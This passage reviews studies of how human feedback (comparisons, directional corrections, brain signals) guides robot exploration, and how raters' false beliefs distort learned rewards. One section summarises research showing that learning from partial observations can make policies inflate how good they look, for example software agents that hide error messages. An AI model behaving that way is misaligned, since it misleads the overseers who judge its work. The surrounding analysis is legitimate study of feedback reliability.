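People also guided the robot through the four rooms. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torné Villasevil, 2023), a master's thesis on an earlier version of the same work, reports that the robot learned the task from scratch using 660 comparisons from two people. A reward learned from the same number of comparisons did not work. This is good evidence that ordinary human answers are accurate enough to guide exploration on a layout that requires a detour, though again it does not show that they overcome a distance reward.

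In the largest human experiment, a simulated robot arm had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet, with no navigation involved. Torne and colleagues recruited 109 acquaintances in 13 countries, who spent about two minutes each and gave 2,678 comparisons in total. The arm, which had first learned from five demonstrations, did better with the crowd's labels than with labels generated by a program. Two physical robot tasks, moving objects and drawing, needed about 130 and 150 labels, also after five demonstrations, but no physical robot had to find its way around a wall.

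To test how the judge's mistakes affect learning, Torne and colleagues added random noise to the distances that the simulated judge compared in the four rooms. The largest noise level was 1, compared with a distance of 1.6 between the start and goal. If that is the standard deviation of independent noise on each distance, the judge would rank two places one room apart in the wrong order about 36% of the time. The robot took longer but still learned to reach the goal. The noisy ranking had three peaks, one at the goal, and the robot learned to go to all three. A robot rewarded for moving up this ranking could have settled on either of the wrong peaks.

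In a harder test, Torné Villasevil used deliberately misleading labels to train the ranking to favour the second-to-last room. The robot still reached the goal room when given it as a destination, but the favoured room lies on the route, so the labels led the robot most of the way. Labels that favoured a dead end on another branch would have better tested whether exploration can still reach the goal despite a mistake like the one in the fork.

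In another test, the labels stopped when the robot entered one of the earlier rooms. The robot still found the goal, but it took longer the earlier the labels stopped. The method failed when the random actions after each breadcrumb were removed, because the policy became less random as it learned and returned to known places without discovering new ones. People's comparisons can rank only the places the robot has reached, so the robot needs another way to reach new ones.

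### Telling the robot which way to turn

From comparisons, the robot learns where to explore from but not what to do there. Corrective feedback such as "more to the left" can provide that guidance. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses such feedback to train a network that takes over from the teacher, so a few hundred corrections can guide a much longer period of exploration.

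They define the ideal correction h as the direction in which a small change to action a would most increase its value Q:

$$h = \frac{\partial Q/\partial a}{\left\|\partial Q/\partial a\right\|}$$

If the action is already the best one, h is zero. A person doesn't calculate any of this, and only has to choose between "clockwise", "counterclockwise" and "already optimal". The network φ learns to predict εh, where ε is a fixed step size. During exploration, the program starts with the action the policy proposes and corrects it repeatedly:

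$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \phi(s,a_k)$$

It stops when the corrections become very small or after a set number of rounds. In the navigation task, ε was 20 degrees. If the robot at the fork heads for the dead end and the detour lies 90 degrees to the left, four corrections turn the robot by 80 degrees. The corrections should shrink towards zero as the total turn nears 90 degrees.

Taken literally, the definition has a weakness at a fork. A slight left turn doesn't raise the value of the action if it only points the robot at a wall, even though a large left turn would. A person who knows the route, or a program that plans it, would still give the feedback "left", so the feedback can be more useful than the definition implies.

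The simulated four-legged robot had to walk to a goal 5 to 15 metres away, past obstacles it could detect with a laser scanner. Its reward was 10 for reaching the goal, -10 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A planner with a map supplied the labels. The network first learned from corrections to random actions, then guided every second episode until a set cut-off. A standard algorithm that learns from stored experience trained the policy on this sparse reward.

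Learning was ineffective without guidance. In results averaged over five runs, the robot learned the task with 350 to 500 directional labels. Simple approval or disapproval needed almost ten times as many labels to reach the same performance, which supports the idea that directional labels carry more information. Demonstrations needed only 50 to 100 labels.

Schiavi and colleagues suggest that demonstrations did so well because simply heading towards the goal works very well in this environment. When they guided exploration with that rule alone, the results closely matched those from demonstrations. The task therefore provides little evidence about dead ends. The study did not test a distance reward on this layout, and such a reward might well have worked.

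A later test with doorways and narrow corridors is more relevant to detours. The policy had already learned in the easier environment, and the correction network adjusted its actions in the new one. The table compares the correction network with the planner, which knew the correct direction. The limit is the largest angle by which each could change the policy's chosen direction.

| Source of corrections | Limit | Success | Collisions |
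|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68% | 4% |
| Learned network | 60° | 65% | 8% |
| Learned network | 180° | 61% | 21% |
| Planner | 60° | 73% | 3% |
| Planner | 180° | 93% | 3% |

The planner did much better when it could turn the robot by more than 60 degrees, so the new layout often required a large change of direction. The network could not learn such changes reliably, and giving it more freedom worsened the results. Schiavi and colleagues conclude that their method suits local adjustments. A robot that has learned to enter a dead end usually needs a larger change.

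They also gave 500 labels themselves in under 40 minutes, more than enough to train a policy in simulation. A physical robot then used that policy to get through several obstacle courses with few collisions. They report no success rate for this trial and did not include a distance reward for comparison.

### Approval from brain signals

Giving feedback takes effort, even when it only means clicking a button. When people see a robot make a mistake, their brains often produce a characteristic electrical response, the error-related potential, which scalp electrodes can detect. *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used this response as evaluative feedback. The signal is faint, and the paper's classifier distinguished good actions from bad ones correctly only 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the person.

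Their method learns a policy from the feedback, much as TAMER does, but uses this policy only as a temporary guide. The guide controls 80% of the episodes at first, and its share falls steadily to zero by the middle of training. Meanwhile, PPO learns a separate policy from the sparse reward. Errors in the guide can slow learning, but they don't change the objective PPO optimizes.

Such noisy labels can still be useful because the network combines many of them, and a small gain in the accuracy of each label can make the combined judgment much more reliable. If an action receives 25 labels with independent errors, the majority is right 69% of the time when each label is 55% accurate, 85% when each is 60% accurate, and 98% when each is 70% accurate.

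Akinola and colleagues tested this in a simulated area of 11 by 12 metres with several obstacles. The goal was fixed, the start varied by at most 20 centimetres in each direction, and the best route took 17 to 19 steps. A program gave 1,000 feedback labels, some deliberately wrong. Over ten runs per condition, guidance from labels that were 60% or 70% accurate led to learning comparable to that from a distance reward, while PPO with the sparse reward alone struggled. The distance reward, which penalised straight-line distance to the goal at every step, also solved the task, so again there was no failure of that reward for feedback to correct.

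After sessions to train and test their classifiers, seven people each watched the robot for 25 minutes. For five of them, the classifier was 60% to 67% accurate and the feedback guided PPO successfully. The other two classifiers were 56% and 57% accurate, and the guides trained on them did not help.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) also uses brain signals, but directly in the reward. At each step, a simulated robot arm earned one minus the estimated probability that a person had noticed an error, combined with rewards for the task. The arm had to pick up a can and move it past other objects. By the last third of training, its average success rate was 39%, compared with 0% for a sparse reward and 54% for a dense one that measured how closely the arm followed an ideal path.

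The dense reward therefore worked better than the feedback and had not failed. Kim and colleagues also replayed signals from an existing dataset of 12 people who had watched a different robot, so nobody was reacting to this arm's movements. The study supports the idea that weak signals can speed up learning when rewards are sparse. It does not test navigation or keeping feedback separate from the goal.

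### Two obstacles where a distance reward failed

The strongest evidence in this group of studies comes from robot arms. In one HuGE task, an arm had to push a puck around two walls. The distance reward added the distance from the arm to the puck and the distance from the puck to the goal, apparently in straight lines. PPO with this reward stalled at an average total of 0.27, with almost no variation between its four runs, which suggests they all stopped at about the same place. PPO with a reward learned from comparisons stalled at 0.26. HuGE reached 0.11, which Torne and colleagues count as success.

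The program that made HuGE's comparisons used the same distance as the failed reward, so the comparisons contained no information about a better route. HuGE probably succeeded because the robot kept returning to several promising states, explored from each, and learned from every run. This supports keeping feedback out of the reward, but it is weaker evidence for the value of human knowledge. In a separate experiment, four people gave 2,780 comparisons, and the arm again learned the task from scratch.

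The other case comes from Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, a follow-up to the brain-signal work of Akinola and colleagues. Their method asks for feedback only when the robot is unsure about its chosen action. A network estimates the evidence that the action is good, e_g, and the evidence that it is bad, e_b, and computes its confidence as

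$$c = \frac{e_g+e_b}{e_g+e_b+2}$$

Confidence is zero when there is no evidence and 0.5 when the evidence totals 2. The program asks a question if confidence is below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the accuracy of the feedback. A second data store keeps only labels that agree with the network's confident predictions. In simulation, this raised the accuracy of the stored labels from 60% to 80%, or from 70% to 88%.

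On the earlier navigation task, Wang and colleagues used 1,000 simulated labels at 60% accuracy and 450 at 70%, with ten runs each. The new method produced better final policies than the older one. The distance reward worked well there too, so the result is again no evidence about escaping a local optimum.

Wang and colleagues then gave a simulated arm a harder task, carrying a block round an obstacle to a fixed goal. This took at least 33 to 41 steps, depending on the starting position. All ten runs with a distance reward failed. They say the arm greedily maximised its reward and could not get over the obstacle. Most runs with the sparse reward alone also struggled. The arm solved the task in most runs when simulated feedback guided exploration and the sparse reward was used to train the policy, with either 1,000 labels at 60% accuracy or 300 at 70%.

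Here a distance reward did fail first on the same layout, and feedback helped beyond the switch to a sparse reward. The selective questions seem to have been important. An arm that asks about every action uses many labels on the easy approach to the obstacle each time an episode restarts. Without selective questions, the guide's performance fell by 55% at 60% accuracy and by 43% at 70% accuracy. At 60% accuracy, the final policy was hardly better than with the sparse reward alone.

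Six people also guided the arm with their brain signals while watching it for 30 one-minute sessions. Four of them gave feedback good enough for the arm to learn the task. For the other two, the classifier was only about 51% accurate, barely above chance.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that human feedback solves a task on which a distance reward leads to a local optimum. But every guided arm was trained from scratch without the distance reward. Wang and colleagues did not test whether feedback could free an arm that had already learned to stop at the obstacle, nor did they combine feedback with the distance reward.

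## When the human teacher is wrong

In the brain-signal experiments, robots learned even when 40% of the labels were wrong. Those errors were independent, as was the noise in the tests of Human Guided Exploration. But people also repeat mistakes. Someone who misremembers the building, misjudges the floor or cannot see where a corridor leads may disapprove of the right detour every time.

### Random errors

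Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, measured how much random errors in feedback slow a robot's learning. A simulated robot had to cross a maze from random starting points up to 24 moves from the goal. A program rated every move as right or wrong and reversed a set share of the ratings at random. The table shows how many steps it took for 99% of the 1,000 training sessions to succeed.

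| Judgements that were wrong | Information per judgement | Steps with feedback only | Steps with feedback and a sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 393 | 393 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 871 | 729 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 5,681 | 5,163 |
| 50% | 0 bits | Never | Never |

The second column follows from information theory. If a yes-or-no judgement is wrong with probability e, it carries

$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

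bits. When half of the judgements are wrong, approval follows a bad move exactly as often as a good one, so it carries no information.

With the sparse reward alone (including a small penalty per step), the robot learned the maze within about 25,000 steps. When it also received feedback that was wrong half the time, and therefore useless, it never learned the maze reliably. The program judged every move, and each judgement changed the policy directly, so the noise probably outweighed the much rarer reward for reaching the goal. Because the robot started from random places, the experiment shows how errors affect learning speed but doesn't test whether feedback gets a robot out of a dead end.

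### Errors that everyone shares

As with the brain signals, designers can correct independent errors by collecting more labels. Suppose the detour passes through a door that used to be locked, and several people judge whether the robot should go that way. If they know the door is open but each answers wrongly 30% of the time through carelessness, a majority vote quickly becomes more reliable as more people are added. If they all believe the door is still locked, each might approve of the detour only 30% of the time, and a majority vote would then be wrong more often than a single person.

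| Number of labels | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, shared false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% |

A reward fitted to the second group's answers with the Bradley–Terry model would score the dead end 0.85 above the detour. Collecting more answers would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Checking whether people agree does not reveal the problem, since any two of them agree 58% of the time in both groups. Filtering the labels can make the problem worse. One of the brain-signal methods kept only the labels that matched its network's confident predictions. If people shared a false belief, the network would confidently predict the majority's answer, and the filter would discard the correct labels.

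### A trial with 211 people

Many researchers have assumed that false beliefs about an environment distort people's feedback. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomized trial with 211 people, most of them undergraduates at Arizona State University. The participants helped plan routes for Elfie, a cartoon elf who had to cross a 6-by-12 grid to reach a cookie without falling into holes. They saw the whole map but never saw Elfie move, so they could not learn by watching.

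Shaheen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to maps that looked like dry grass or like ice, and measured how the participants judged and planned routes at the start. They then told each participant, again at random, either that the ground was stable and the edges of the holes were completely safe, or that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal stayed the same. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge.

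Everyone then gave three kinds of feedback in random order, each on five maps. In the comparison game, they chose the better of two routes. In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to new places. In the stopping game, they placed obstacles that made Elfie keep the route up to the obstacle and replan the rest.

To score the feedback, Shaheen and colleagues computed the best route on each map for stable ground and for slippery ground. They measured how far each participant's routes lay from both, using dynamic time warping, which matches up the points of two routes and adds up the gaps. The score was

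$$Y = \frac{d_{\text{stable}} + (125 - d_{\text{slippery}})}{2}$$

where 125 is the distance between a straight route and one that hugs the edge of the grid. If a map's two best routes were 125 apart, a participant who followed the stable-ground route exactly would score 0, and one who followed the slippery-ground route would score 125.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the main result. Negative numbers in the first, third and fourth rows mean that the safe message reduced perceived danger or moved feedback towards the routes for stable ground.

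| Effect | Maps with grass | Maps with ice |
|---|---|---|
| Safe message on perceived danger | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| One unit of perceived danger on feedback | +0.45 | +0.36 |
| Safe message on feedback, through perceived danger | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) |
| Safe message on feedback, by other routes | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The last two rows add up to a large total effect, about one standard deviation on both kinds of map. Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between preferences, corrections and stopping, so they report one set of effects for all three. This gives a designer no reason to expect that switching from preferences to corrections would solve the problem, although the effects may not be equal.

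The evidence is strongest for the total effect, because participants received their messages at random. The danger ratings were not randomly assigned, so the split between the last two rows depends on more assumptions. Some participants may have simply done what they thought was expected of them, although Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground without saying which route to choose. The two messages also contradicted each other completely, whereas real misconceptions are often subtler.

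### A safe shortcut that people fear

Shaheen and colleagues did not train an agent on the feedback, so we can only infer its effect on learned routes. We can use their model of the task to see how it could work. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the cookie has a reward of +10, and falling into a hole has a reward of −100. On slippery ground, Elfie slips from a tile beside a hole with probability 1/3.

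Suppose a shortcut takes 6 moves and passes one tile beside a hole, while the long way round takes 12 moves. The ground is in fact stable, so without discounting the shortcut is worth 4 and the long way is worth −2. A person who believes the ground is slippery expects a fall on the fourth move one time in three, for a total of −104. The shortcut then seems to be worth

$$\tfrac23\cdot 4 + \tfrac13\cdot(-104) = -32$$

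and the person chooses the long way. Even an imagined slip chance of 6% would be enough to tip the choice.

Most reward-learning algorithms assume that the person knows how the world works. Such an algorithm must attribute the choice of the long way to the person's preferences, so it learns a penalty for the tile beside the hole. Any penalty above 6 reverses the ranking, and matching the person's estimate of −32 requires a penalty of 36. The robot then avoids a safe shortcut for as long as it uses this reward.

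The consequences are worse if the only route to the goal passes that tile. That route earns −32 under the learned reward, while standing still earns −1 per step, so in any episode shorter than 32 steps the robot does best by not moving. The person's feedback has then created a new way for the robot to get stuck, and better exploration cannot fix it because the reward itself is wrong.

### Beliefs about what the robot can do

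A person may know the terrain and still misjudge the robot's ability. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. A rater who overestimates the car's ability will prefer the cliff road, and the car may learn to take it and fall off.

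The test used a simulated grid of seven by seven cells, with a reward of 200 at the goal and −200 at two cliff cells. The robot took a fixed share of its actions at random, to represent any limit on its abilities. A program chose between runs using an assumed value for that share, which could be wrong. The table shows the robot's average return after training on the program's choices.

| Random actions the rater assumed | Robot with 0% | Robot with 10% | Robot with 30% | Robot with 50% |
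|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. With 10% random actions, it was better to assume a perfect robot.

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs about a car's ability affect their choices. They showed some participants a video of a self-driving car that drove well, and others a video of one that drifted across lanes and crashed. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each pair showing a faster run and a more cautious one. With 46 people per group, those who had seen the crashes preferred caution more often (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that had seen no video. The analysis also left out 121 of the 259 participants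 and every answer given with less than extreme confidence, so the study is moderate evidence at best. Its result does fit an earlier finding by MacGlashan and colleagues that people judge an action against what the learner usually does.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the robot's limits, or showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of training. This advice could backfire in the fork example. A rater who learns that the robot completes the detour only one time in ten may stop approving of it, and the robot would lose the practice it needs. Under their own theory, the rater should consider the best policy the robot could learn from the feedback, not its current one. The rater should therefore approve of the detour from the start if that policy completes it reliably, but not if the robot is too wide for the gap.

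### What raters cannot see

People often judge a run from one camera. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what training does when raters see only part of what happens. After seeing the observations o, the person considers various runs τ possible and gives each a probability B(τ | o). If G(τ) is what a run is really worth to the person, their feedback reflects the average

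$$G_{\text{obs}}(o)=\sum_{\tau}B(\tau\mid o)\,G(\tau)$$

Standard reward learning treats this average as the real value, so it favours runs that look good. Lang and colleagues prove that if the resulting policy is not the best one, it shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation means that people overestimate the policy's runs more than they overestimate the best policy's. Overjustification means that the policy gives up real value so that people underestimate its runs less than the best policy's. The proof assumes that the same situation always looks the same to the person.

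Both can happen at the fork. Suppose the camera covers the fork and the dead end, but neither the detour nor the dock. Arriving at the dock is worth 1 and any other ending is worth 0. When the robot drives out of view, the rater assumes a 50% chance that it arrived. A completed detour and a run that stops just round the corner then both score 0.5. The feedback rewards the robot for entering the detour but not for finishing it, so it raises p but not q.

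There could also be a longer route that stays in view and is worth only 0.8 because it takes more time. It would score 0.8, so the robot would learn to take it instead of the better detour.

Lang and colleagues illustrate their theory with software agents that hide error messages or print needless logs. They did not test it on people or robots.

### A detour or a mistake?

When a robot turns away from its goal, the rater has to decide whether it is taking a detour or making a mistake. Suppose the robot turns into a corridor that the rater thinks has a 30% chance of leading to the goal, and the rater approves of such a turn only if the chance is above 50%.

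A rater who trusts the robot takes the turn as evidence. If they expect the robot to enter the corridor 80% of the time when it is open and 20% when it is not, Bayes' rule raises the chance to

$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2}=63\%$$

and they approve. A rater who has just watched the robot drive in circles thinks it turns at random, so the chance stays at 30% and they disapprove. The two raters saw the same turn and had the same idea of the building.

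Early in training, the sceptical rater is right that the robot moves more or less at random, but still discourages the correct turn. To help the robot learn, the rating should reflect whether the corridor leads to the goal, regardless of why the robot turned. A rater can't find out where the corridor leads by watching the robot hesitate at the fork.

Even a rater who knows the building may be too short-sighted. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulates a demonstrator who discounts the future too heavily. The heavier the discounting, the more the demonstrator prefers a nearby waypoint to the goal. Suppose a person counts the dead end, three moves away, as a partial success worth 0.3, and the goal, 14 moves away, as worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the goal is clearly better, at 0.87 against 0.29. With a factor of 0.85, the dead end is better,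 at 0.18 against 0.10, so the person's feedback favors the dead end just as the distance reward does.

### Giving raters a map

A map of the whole layout, with the robot's route drawn on it, would show raters whether the corridor is open. Shaheen and colleagues' participants had a map that showed every hole, but their feedback still depended on what they believed about the ground. No experiment described here compares feedback with and without a map.

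Raters who have a map still need a criterion for judging clips. In the first three moves from the fork, the dead-end branch brings the robot 3 units closer to the goal, while the detour takes it 1 unit further away. A rater who judges the clip by its immediate gain prefers the dead end, while one who judges by *regret*, meaning how much worse a decision is than the best available one, prefers the detour. When the distance reward comes at the end, a perfect detour is worth 1 and the dead end is worth −2, so entering the dead end has a regret of 3 and entering the detour has none.

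In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer people toward one or the other of these two ways of judging. Participants learned the rules of a delivery game, saw its full map and compared short routes.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards immediate gain | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
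| Showed each route's score on the chosen measure | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught people to work out the measure | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Taught it in one game, tested in another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Significant but small | Small, not significant |

Showing people the regret of each route worked, but computing regret requires the true reward and the best route. A designer who has both could train the robot on shortest-path distance and would not need the rater. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" requires neither, and rewards learned from the answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than rewards learned from a neutral question. The groups were small, though, and the game had no misleading distance reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that people's choices fitted regret fairly well without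 any steering. This suggests that people may judge a necessary detour favourably, provided they know where it leads.

Raters could instead give feedback after seeing a simulated outcome, as in *RLHS* (2025), so they don't have to predict it. For the robot, this would mean continuing the simulated run to the dock or the wall before asking the rater. The paper tested the method on chatbots that give advice, not on robots. In the fork example, the method would help only if the simulated robot could complete the detour, since otherwise the rater would see the robot fail.

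### Modelling what raters believe

If raters keep their false beliefs, an algorithm can try to allow for them. The method in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) starts with a person's actions on tasks whose goals are known. It assumes that the person acts nearly optimally given what they believe about the world, and searches for the beliefs that best explain their actions. It then uses those beliefs to interpret the person's actions when the goal is unknown.

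Under this method, the person in the shortcut example would plan routes to several known places. If they always kept away from holes, even when that took many extra moves, the algorithm could infer that they expect to slip, so it would not need to make up a penalty for the tile. One practice task would not be enough, because almost anything a person does in a single task is consistent with a belief that every move leads straight to the goal.

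In a simulated grid, Reddy and colleagues accurately inferred the rewards of a demonstrator with false beliefs, while a standard method that assumed correct beliefs failed. They also had 12 people play a spacecraft-landing game, and the players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. When a program translated their commands to produce the movements they seemed to expect, the players landed more often and crashed less. This is good evidence that people act on false beliefs that a program can estimate. However, these were beliefs about physics rather than hidden routes, and the program learned from people's actions rather than their judgements of a robot.

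An algorithm that knows a rater's beliefs may still be unable to infer what the rater values. In the camera example, suppose the algorithm knows that the rater gives a vanished robot a 50% chance of having arrived. The feedback then determines only the average of the values the rater places on arriving and on stopping out of sight. An average of 0.5 fits both a rater who values arriving at 1 and stopping at 0 and a rater who values them the other way round. Lang and colleagues show that such ambiguity sometimes disappears, for instance when other runs establish the value of one outcome. In those cases, small errors in the model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the result. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends this theory, but it also assumes that the algorithm knows how the person forms beliefs.

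Another approach is to ask people separately what is possible and what is good. *RENEW* (2026) gives the example of an agent that plans with a faulty model of a maze and imagines passing through walls. Someone who judges only how good the result is may prefer that run because it reaches the goal sooner, but someone who judges whether the movement is possible will reject it. The method uses people's judgments of what is possible to repair the agent's model. It relies on those judgments being right, so it would not help when people wrongly believe that the ground is slippery.

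### Editing the scene

A correction can mislead the algorithm even when the person is right, because it changes several things at once. If someone pulls a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the edge of the table and takes a longer path. The algorithm may treat any of these changes as the reason for the correction.

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let the person change the scene instead. The robot repeats the same movement in a virtual scene while the person moves objects until the movement is acceptable. Because the movement never changes, the reason for the edit must lie in the object the person moved.

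In Ngui and colleagues' main test, a robot arm had to avoid a laptop that stood next to an irrelevant cup. None of the models learned from corrections to the arm's path that the laptop was the reason for them. When the edits moved the laptop away instead, one model learned roughly the right area to avoid, while two others marked too wide an area. The successful model relied on hand-built measurements of the arm's position relative to each object. The researchers made all the edits themselves and have not yet run a study with other users, so nobody knows how ordinary people would edit a scene.

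A person who wrongly fears a shortcut because of a hole might fill in the hole and then accept the same route. The edit would show that they objected to the hole and not to short routes in general, but it would not show that the ground was safe all along. A designer would still have to notice the false belief, though they would at least know where to look.

### Keeping feedback out of the reward

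Using feedback only to guide exploration limits the harm from a rater's mistake, even if nobody notices it. If the robot sometimes tries the shortcut, it will learn from a sparse reward with a per-step penalty that the shortcut is safe and faster, even if the rater believes otherwise.

The evidence for this protection comes mostly from tests with random errors. Human Guided Exploration was also given misleading labels, but these favoured a room on the way to the goal, so following them could still bring the robot closer to it.

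The protection also fails if the rater can stop the robot. Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may never let the robot attempt the action that would prove them wrong. For example, a person who believes the shortcut is slippery will press the stop button each time the robot approaches the edge, so neither will learn that the ground is firm.
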